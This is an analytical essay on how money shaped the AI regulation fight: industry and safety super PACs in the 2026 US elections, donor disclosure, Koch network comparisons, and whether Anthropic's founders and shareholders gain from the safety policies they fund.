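Donors funded AI safety research, training and policy advice for about ten years before large sums went into elections. Foundations and charities cannot legally support candidates, so from 2025 both sides of the AI regulation debate relied on individual donors, 501(c)(4) groups and super PACs.

### Leading the Future and its allies

The industry side moved first, with the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025. This network of super PACs wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It announced about $100 million at launch and had raised just over half of that by the end of the year, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest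 general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. One arm of the network, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes how the founders copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent heavily to defeat a few critics, including Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and to help supporters in both parties. Such a group can succeed without changing many elections if Brown's defeat convinces other politicians that criticising crypto is dangerous.

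These super PACs also give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and produces a high success rate. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this rate can be misleading. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its 2026 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Other groups besides Leading the Future were also active. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) led by the former Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, supports the administration's approach to AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future backs Republicans who favour AI. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and with Google it supports another focused on California's state legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

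Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. This total doesn't measure spending against regulation, because it includes money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million in two gifts to a group that wants more regulation. If both gifts are counted, they make up about a fifth of the total. The Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, describes all the money as an effort to elect friendly candidates, although Anthropic barred the recipient from using its gifts that way.

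The Center's main objection is that a few companies with a financial interest have too much say in how the government regulates them. That objection applies to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI's president. But a total that combines two opponents' money can't show how strong either was.

### How safety money reached elections

Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that became the main political group on the safety side. It works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

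Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026, citing the dangers that people will misuse AI and that AI systems will act outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026). It announced another $20 million gift in July, saying that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

That condition may matter less than it appears. Suppose a group has $25 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on education and $5 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can obey the condition and still move $20 million of the other donors' money into elections. Whether Public First Action shifted money this way depends on what it would have spent on education without Anthropic, which outsiders can't know.

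Anthropic's staff could give without any such condition. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million the super PAC raised that quarter, and it passed nearly all of that total to Jobs and Democracy.

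OpenAI's employees were less united. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the company's most generous political donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to a New York candidate whom Brockman's super PAC was trying to defeat, and to groups supporting him. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

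Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The donors included a researcher at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports. People paid partly from research grants could thus contribute to election spending that was illegal for their employers.

Some of the $48 million had little to do with extinction or loss of control. Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4), draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) classifies it as populist because it objects mainly to who controls AI and wants to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, has a similar aim.

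Both sides described their spending as a defence. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. He did not want a rich and ruthless group to frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto's donors had in 2024. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

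### The race for Alex Bores's seat

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. He co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan that the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win. The next month, Leading the Future pledged to stop him.

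By February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First Action's Democratic super PAC entered the race with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sums grew many times over before the June vote.

Leading the Future objected to Bores's views on AI, but an early advertisement instead attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and accused him of profiting from technology that the government used to deport immigrants. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future's network. The Nation (2026) complains that AI super PACs' advertisements often do not mention AI, and compares them with those of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

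Political scientist David Primo told ABC News that such spending might be "democracy functioning really well", because the donors act openly and try to persuade voters. The Palantir advertisement weakens his argument, because Democratic voters learned something about Bores from it but could not learn that its funders disliked a law on reporting AI accidents.

The final totals vary with what reporters counted:

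| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | Safety groups generally, against Leading the Future |
| WYSU | Not separated | Not separated | More than $29 million from AI and technology groups |

The radio station WYSU (2026) reported the highest of these figures. Part of the gap comes from smaller groups such as You Can Push Back, launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. In both counts that list the two sides separately, Bores's supporters spent roughly twice as much as his opponents.

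Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. On election night Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed.

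The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. This is weak evidence, since little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign, and Calvin was on Bores's side. Bores told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

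The effect on other politicians probably mattered more than the seat. Kovacevich thought Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who regulated AI without the industry's agreement would face attacks, and that Public First Action wanted to promise such people protection. The safety side did not prove that its protection worked, but it did show that when the industry attacks a politician, that politician's supporters might outspend the attackers, which makes the threat less frightening to other legislators.

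In the other primaries, Leading the Future mostly followed the crypto industry's example. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won, and only one had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Since both groups often backed favourites, these records show little about the influence of their money.

### The November results

The industry network then pulled back. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. This was probably because AI had become unpopular. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

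Gage puts the AI-focused super PACs' spending for the whole cycle at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. Those groups had entered politics to resist the industry's money, and they spent about 60% more than the industry side. Stan reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network also supported Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina. Most of the Republicans supported by Public First Action lost too, but its Democrats did well, including Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill.

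The named candidates whom Gage and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, discuss fit a simple pattern:

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, none lost | None won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | None won, 4 lost |

Of these 17 candidates, every Democrat won and every Republican lost except Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First had supported in his primary. Party alone would therefore have predicted 16 of the 17 results. The list leaves out most safe seats, so it is not a full record of what the groups did. But in Florida's 25th district, the industry's candidate was a Democrat and won, while Public First's was a Republican and lost, so the result followed party even though it was a defeat for AI regulation.

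The populist groups claimed the best record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the two groups had ten targets between them. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whose race was still too close to call the morning after the election. Party doesn't explain his defeat, so it may be the best evidence that AI money changed a result, though one close race can't establish much.

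*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though larger shares said the same of corruption and the cost of living. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which wants regulation, but it rightly calls the effect of AI on the congressional results unclear. The industry's spending failed to produce a Congress friendlier to it, but the results don't show that safety donors' spending helped their own side. Koch's donors had similarly failed to win Nikki Haley the Republican nomination.

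### Which side named its donors

Public First Action says that AI companies should be more open about their systems, but it was less open about its own donors than Leading the Future was. The sharpest criticism came from within the AI safety community. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* appeared before the June primary in Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center, which also runs the Tarbell fellowships.

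Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The only donor it had publicly named was Anthropic, whose gift could not be used for election spending. Transformer argued that the $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom the public could not identify. At that time no other AI-related 501(c)(4) was sending money to super PACs.

Some safety donors gave openly, by contributing directly to the super PACs. They included the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that hiding donors behind a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington; the Koch network, for example, used Freedom Partners this way. But Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, while Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

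The share of Public First Action's money that came from undisclosed donors probably grew. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, and the other donors could stay anonymous unless they gave directly to the super PACs.

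Leading the Future named all of its super PACs' donors, but its openness also had limits. It funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has other donors whose names are not public. The Brockmans gave as individuals, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms. The AI company Perplexity may not spend money on federal elections because it is a government contractor, but a legally separate entity, Perplex AI, gave $100,000.

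It is also unclear where some of Leading the Future's money went. The network paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's reporting. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If so, voters could see who funded the industry's campaign but not who received the money, whereas Public First Action's donors were undisclosed.

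Transformer also mentions a third group, Dream NYC, which supported Bores with money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Dream NYC's close ties to his campaign led a government accountability group to raise the possibility of illegal coordination.

Others on the safety side criticised Public First Action's choice of candidates. In a reply under Transformer's article, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused the group of supporting Trump loyalists with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and of alienating possible allies on the left by intervening in bitter primaries. The defeat of most of its Republicans in November partly supports this complaint, but the Democratic wave would probably have beaten moderate Republicans too. The group has a reason to keep seeking Republican support, because a Republican president can veto what a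 Democratic Congress passes. In July it had announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### The Koch groups' work on AI

The Koch network joined the industry's campaign against strict AI safety rules. Documents that reporters obtained in late 2025 show that it also tried, through Americans for Prosperity, to shape the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then to help carry it out. The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for fewer regulatory barriers to AI and faster permits for data centres. Americans for Prosperity links data centres, which use a lot of electricity, to its older support for producing more oil and gas.

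The group's influence on the plan is doubtful. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on it, and many technology companies wanted the same things as the group. In his first week back in office, Trump had also ordered his staff to remove barriers to AI. Americans for Prosperity was pushing for policies the administration already favored, much as it had with the 2017 tax cuts.

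Faster AI development would also benefit Charles Koch's company. Don Wiener of the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog critical of the Koch network, describes Koch Inc. as a major player in the data centre business as well as in petrochemicals (quoted in Pacifici, 2026, *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom*). Koch Inc.'s subsidiary Molex, for example, makes the connectors that link servers.

Charles Koch's beliefs could explain the network's position without these sales, though critics can reasonably point to them. He opposed regulation decades before anyone built a data centre for AI, and his groups would probably oppose strict AI rules even if his company sold nothing to the industry. His business interests favour the same position. Local politics have turned against both his beliefs and his business on this issue. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on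 the same day that Democrats won Congress.

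## Whether the donors gain from the policies they fund

Charles Koch's business and his beliefs both favour fast permits for data centres, so his support for them can't settle which matters more to him. One way to approach the problem is to ask of each policy whether the donor would be richer if it passed. For someone who owns part of a company, a rough answer is

$$G = k \times s \times \Delta V$$

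where $\Delta V$ is the change in the company's value if the policy passes, $s$ is the donor's share of the company and $k$ is the part of the gain that she keeps and does not give away. Suppose she owns 10% of a company, a new law would add $1 billion to its value, and she has promised half her shares to charity. She gains $50 million, and so do the charities.

A policy can be both sound and profitable, so a donor who gains from one is not necessarily acting out of greed. The most useful cases for judging motives are those where a donor's stated principles would cost her money.

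### Koch's refineries and his principles

Koch Inc. refines oil in Minnesota and Texas, runs pipelines, and makes fertiliser, chemicals and paper. Environmental rules affect nearly all of these businesses. In 2000 the company agreed to pay a $30 million penalty, then a record, over more than 300 oil spills. A 2014 Rolling Stone article put its greenhouse gas emissions at about 24 million tonnes a year, so a carbon charge of $20 a tonne would have cost it about $480 million annually. Charles and David each owned about 42% of the company, and each would have lost about $200 million a year if it could not raise its prices. Its customers would probably have paid much of the charge.

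The Koch brothers stood to gain a great deal from the climate and tax campaigns they funded. Americans for Prosperity, part of the Koch network, asked politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue, and more than 400 officials had signed by 2013. The network also promoted the 2017 tax cuts, which lowered the federal tax rate on corporate profits from 35% to 21%.

Some of the rules the Koch network opposed may have protected its founder from competition. For decades after 1977, no company built a large new refinery in the United States, partly because environmental permits were slow and expensive to get. The lack of new refineries helped companies that already owned one, including Koch's.

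Ethanol is a clearer conflict between principle and profit. Koch's company made ethanol and blended it into petrol, and the government gave blenders a tax credit of 45 cents a gallon. Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2011, and Charles Koch wrote the next year that his company had been the only major producer to argue for ending it. He also wanted to abolish the rule that makes refiners use ethanol, but that is weaker evidence of principle because the rule costs refiners money.

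Shorter sentences for drug offences don't benefit an oil company, but the network also backed a proposal to make prosecutors prove criminal intent for more offences, which the Justice Department said would make corporate crime harder to punish. The 2018 sentencing law did not include that proposal. Koch has traced his interest in criminal justice partly to a federal prosecution of his own company over benzene emissions at its Texas refinery, which ended in 2001 with a guilty plea and $20 million in payments. On immigration, a large employer may gain a little from a bigger workforce, but legal status for people who arrived as children would have made almost no difference to Koch's profits.

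I think Koch's principles explain his full list of positions better than his profits do, since they also predict the positions that cost him money or earned him nothing. Profit may matter more in explaining the network's size. Hundreds of other rich people came to his seminars, and even those who didn't share his principles could want lower taxes and fewer inspections.

### Muehlhauser's warning

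Luke Muehlhauser made a similar point about free-market economics in his 2017 study for Open Philanthropy. He thought luck played a very large part in the movement's success and that the economic troubles of the 1970s gave it an opportunity. But he suggested that the biggest single reason may have been that its policies could be expected to benefit and flatter big business and wealthy individuals. They could afford to spread the ideas and had a reason to keep paying. If he was right, the same methods might work less well for a movement whose ideas don't enrich any particular group.

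He contrasted this with American environmentalism, whose campaigns tend to obstruct large companies' projects. The benefits of these campaigns are spread thinly over many people and are often felt far away or much later, and protecting a wilderness may not benefit any donor materially. Yet the movement grew enormously in the 1960s and 1970s. Foundations gave many of the new groups their first money, but the largest organisations came to depend mainly on individuals and small donors.

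Muehlhauser found that much of the environmental movement's success was unplanned. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and it later became one of the movement's most effective legal tools. The main environmental groups had played almost no part in writing or passing it. Ideas can therefore succeed without rich beneficiaries, but there is little in Muehlhauser's example that a foundation could copy.

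In 2017, a few large donors paid for most AI safety work, as with free-market economics. The benefits of success would be spread over everyone, including people not yet born, as with environmentalism. The donors did not stand to profit, so the field depended on them to keep giving out of conviction. The rise of one AI company has since changed that.

### Who owns Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. According to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and Cari Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined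 to name the nonprofit.

This sets Moskovitz's $k$ for Anthropic to zero in the formula above. But if he still advises the nonprofit, he keeps some interest, because a rise in Anthropic's value gives him more money to direct. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders can't check who controls it or whether it pays for AI policy work. That is strange, given that these donors' main funder publishes its grants. Koch has done something comparable with part of his fortune. Forbes reported in 2023 that he had given more than $5 billion of company stock to two nonprofits.

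Moskovitz's public statements now run against Anthropic's commercial interest. He told the Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". His fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, has fought strict AI rules. If he still owns Meta shares, such rules could also reduce their value.

Some of his advisers had closer ties to Anthropic than he did. Muehlhauser sat on its board in 2023 but, according to Levine, had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and at that time its director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. The largest private fortune in this circle is not the donors', so critics who look only at the donors' holdings would miss it.

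That fortune belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, they hold about 240 million shares each. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the $83 price at which the company first sold shares to the public, the pledge comes to

$$7 \times 240 \text{ million} \times \$83 \times 0.8 \approx \$112 \text{ billion}$$

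which is also the figure in Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Each founder would keep about $4 billion. As recently as March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO, and its shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That fall cut the value of the pledged shares by nearly $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has given away in its history.

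Most of the money is not yet available. According to Pollard, many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with its own, and it matched early employees' gifts three to one. It also plans to put 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

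Suppose a new law would lower Anthropic's share price by 10%. Each founder would lose about $2 billion, including $400 million they plan to keep and $1.6 billion they plan to give away. The pledge therefore removes most of their personal financial interest in opposing the law, but founders who care deeply about malaria or AI safety would still have a reason to dislike it. They may even find it easier to oppose a costly rule for the sake of charity than for their own sake.

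Anthropic's founders could give away their shares without weakening their control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, chooses most of the board. The seven founders will be among the largest potential donors to AI safety and will also have great power over a company that safety groups want to regulate.

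The donors on the other side of the elections have a more obvious financial interest in the policies they fund. Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have money in AI companies and have paid for a campaign against strict rules for those companies.

### Whether strict rules protect the leading companies

Critics of AI safety donors usually allege a less obvious gain: strict rules would help the largest AI companies by keeping smaller ones out. In 2023 Deborah Raji said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". She named OpenAI and Anthropic as likely winners. Several people connected to Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted licensing, including Jason Matheny of RAND and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security.

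The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on paperwork and testing. A company with revenue of $32 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in the first half of 2026, would spend under 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. A licensing requirement adds another barrier, because a regulator can refuse a newcomer or take a long time to decide.

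Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would specifically burden companies with vast resources. He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems that the rules would not cover. His reply is sound only if lawmakers write that exemption. It also overlooks companies that are small today but want to build advanced models, and she is worried about future competition. Anthropic's position did not fully fit the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it.

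Congress never passed a licensing law, and the main state bills since then have not required licenses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in 2026. The main requirements of SB 53, such as publishing a safety plan, apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

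Levine's reply fits these laws better than Raji's argument does, because most start-ups are exempt. But the burden Levine described is tiny. A $1 million fine is too small to matter much to a company of Anthropic's size, and the law probably changes the company's value very little either way. Raji's argument is stronger for companies just above the exemption threshold. One with revenue of $600 million would spend about 0.8% of it on our hypothetical $5 million compliance cost, more than 50 times the leading company's share.

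Anthropic's support for AI bills grew as the bills became cheaper to comply with, a pattern that should interest critics more. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the far weaker SB 53. It omits Dario Amodei's August 2024 letter to the governor, in which he wrote that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 also requires much that Anthropic was already doing, such as publishing a safety policy, so complying costs Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that had done none of this. A company can gain from a rule in this way even if the rule excludes no start-ups.

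The answer to the test therefore varies greatly with the policy:

| Policy | Some of its supporters | Likely effect on owners of a leading US AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Anthropic, researchers at funded think tanks | Gain, because Chinese rivals have less computing power |
| Licences for advanced AI | Altman, Matheny, Scharre | Possible gain, if licences keep newcomers out |
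| Safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic, Encode AI | Small cost, perhaps less than rivals bear |
| Liability for harm | Jaan Tallinn | Loss |
| An enforced slowdown | Moskovitz | Probably a large loss |

Chip controls match donors' interests best, although critics of AI safety funding talk about them less than about licensing. Slowdowns match those interests worst. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It would struggle to pay for them unless its revenue keeps growing fast. A freeze would also hold back Anthropic's challengers, but that benefit would not make up for the lost growth.

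Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world, if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Critics call such warnings "doom marketing", a way of advertising how powerful a product is. Anthropic also risked little by making the suggestion, since nobody expected those conditions to be met soon. The technology newsletter Newcomer accepts that regulation often helps established companies, but argues that Anthropic's long record of worry about AI shows that it is sincere. The company also told investors that its stance might bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Companies routinely list even remote risks in IPO filings, but this backlash had already begun with the Trump administration's attacks.

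### If AI companies' shares pay for AI safety

It would not take much of the new wealth to change who funds the field. If Anthropic's founders gave away a tenth of their pledged shares each year, and a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive

$$\$112 \text{ billion} \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = \$560 \text{ million}$$

a year. That is slightly more than the largest AI safety donors gave in 2025. The founders may start slowly, as rich donors often do, and may prefer other causes. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he expected them to follow through eventually.

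AI safety would then have wealthy backers, as Muehlhauser thought free-market economics had. But while a factory owner among Koch's guests who paid to weaken regulators could expect higher profits, an Anthropic shareholder who pays for strict AI rules may reduce the profits that fund the donations. Shareholders could replenish what they give only as long as the company prospers, so some of the work they fund could leave them with less to donate.

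Donors can ease this tension by choosing the parts of AI safety that don't threaten the value of their shares. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risks without slowing them down, for the practical reason that companies are more likely to accept them. But if thousands of shareholders reason the same way, technical research and safety testing will grow quickly while groups that want a halt, such as PauseAI, get little, even if nobody directs the money that way. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money because doing so serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone is weak evidence for that, because funders reject applicants for many reasons, including doubts about their methods.

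Employees also do not always give as their employers would like. Some OpenAI staff donated to a candidate whom the company's president was spending money to defeat. Anthropic's employees may be equally independent, though few have yet had the chance to donate large sums against the company's interest.

Safety testing raises the sharpest conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky acknowledged soon afterwards that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Even an honest reviewer funded this way might hesitate to publish a finding that would cut its donors' wealth by billions.

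The amount of scrutiny would also depend on the stock market. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* observes that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will fall too. A serious accident could cause such a fall and leave investigators short of money when the public most needed them. Foundations can reduce this risk by selling donated shares early and holding other assets. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has said his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but it is well placed to receive the new money.

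Some organisations have rules about whose money they accept. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center also turns down personal gifts from employees of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies, and several other groups have published no policy on gifts from AI company employees. Stricter rules make a group more dependent on donors without ties to the industry, who are scarce. Even the field's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic, and the nonprofit that now holds their shares has still not been named.

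## Party allies, public support and policy results compared

### How much each network spent

AI safety donors have already spent far more than the donors who built up law and economics. By Open Philanthropy's count, conservative foundations gave that field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars. Prices rose about 3% more by January 2019, when Open Philanthropy granted $55 million to CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Both sums covered five years, so

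$$\frac{55}{9 \times 1.03} \approx 5.9$$

and one think tank got nearly six times as much as the whole field of law and economics.

That ratio depends heavily on the years chosen. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* says the Olin Foundation alone spent more than $68 million on law and economics from 1977 to 2002. The table gives rough conversions of these and other sums to 2025 prices. The Olin row assumes that a typical dollar was spent in the early 1990s.

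| Funding | Amount at the time | Per year, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Law and economics, 1985–1989 | $4.45 million | $2.5 million |
| Olin on law and economics, 1977–2002 | $68 million | $6 million |
| First grant to CSET, 2019 | $55 million | $14 million |
| Koch network's plan for 2015–2016 | $889 million | $600 million |
| Largest AI safety donors, 2025 | $535 million | $535 million |

On the longer count, CSET's first grant was a little over twice Olin's yearly rate. The AI safety network as a whole is closer in size to the Koch network of the mid-2010s. Koch's donors wanted to change American policy, though, while much of the AI safety money pays for technical research, some of it abroad.

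Totals are a poor guide to influence when other people are paying for the opposite result. Suppose a group spends $10 million on an obscure legal question that nobody else cares about, and another $10 million on a bill that companies spend $90 million to defeat. A simple way to compare the two is the group's share of all the money spent on the question:

$$s = \frac{F}{F + O}$$

where $F$ is the group's spending and $O$ is its opponents'. The share is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. Arguments and votes matter as well, but the formula helps to explain how $4.45 million went so far. Liberals had a large legal network in the 1980s, yet hardly any donor was paying law schools not to teach economics.

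The best figures for AI come from elections. Safety and populist groups supplied 61% of the two sides' spending on the 2026 races, according to Gage's totals. The balance was also shifting toward them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the industry's main super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter. But these figures leave out companies' lobbyists, trade associations, and officials in the Trump administration, who oppose the safety groups for free. There is no reliable figure for $O$ in fights over legislation, and the safety groups' share there is probably much lower.

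Leicht warns in *The Flood*, an essay from the summer of 2026, that large, visible spending on AI safety also attracts spending against it. If one side spends $20 million and the other $10 million, the first accounts for 67% of the total. If each then spends another $20 million, the first side's share falls to 57%, although its spending has doubled. He thinks opponents may not need to match the money, because a scandal about its source can do the same damage at a fraction of the cost.

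### Friends in both parties

The conservative legal movement and the Koch network both quarrelled with Donald Trump, but they were allied with the Republican Party, and Senate rules made that alliance especially valuable. The Senate has confirmed lower-court judges by simple majority since 2013 and Supreme Court justices since 2017, and it can pass tax cuts the same way under special budget rules. A party with the White House and a bare Senate majority can therefore give such allies much of what they want without any votes from the other party.

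A law to regulate AI companies usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and neither party has had that many since early 2010, so AI safety groups have a practical reason to seek support from both. Horizon fellows work for Democratic and Republican senators, and Public First Action supports a separate super PAC for each party.

Muehlhauser wrote around the end of 2024, however, that most people working on AI policy were personally left of centre and had more contacts on the left. He considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected.

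*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (Todd, 2025) reported that Good Ventures, one of the field's largest donors, had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for another AI safety donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures had left had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money.

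Muehlhauser described a narrower policy. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, though the boundaries were fuzzy. It still funded groups that worked with Republicans, including Horizon, and his team recommended other conservative projects to other donors. He said good proposals were scarcer than money. But the policy may have contributed to this shortage, because founders have less reason to plan a conservative group if the largest donor has already ruled it out.

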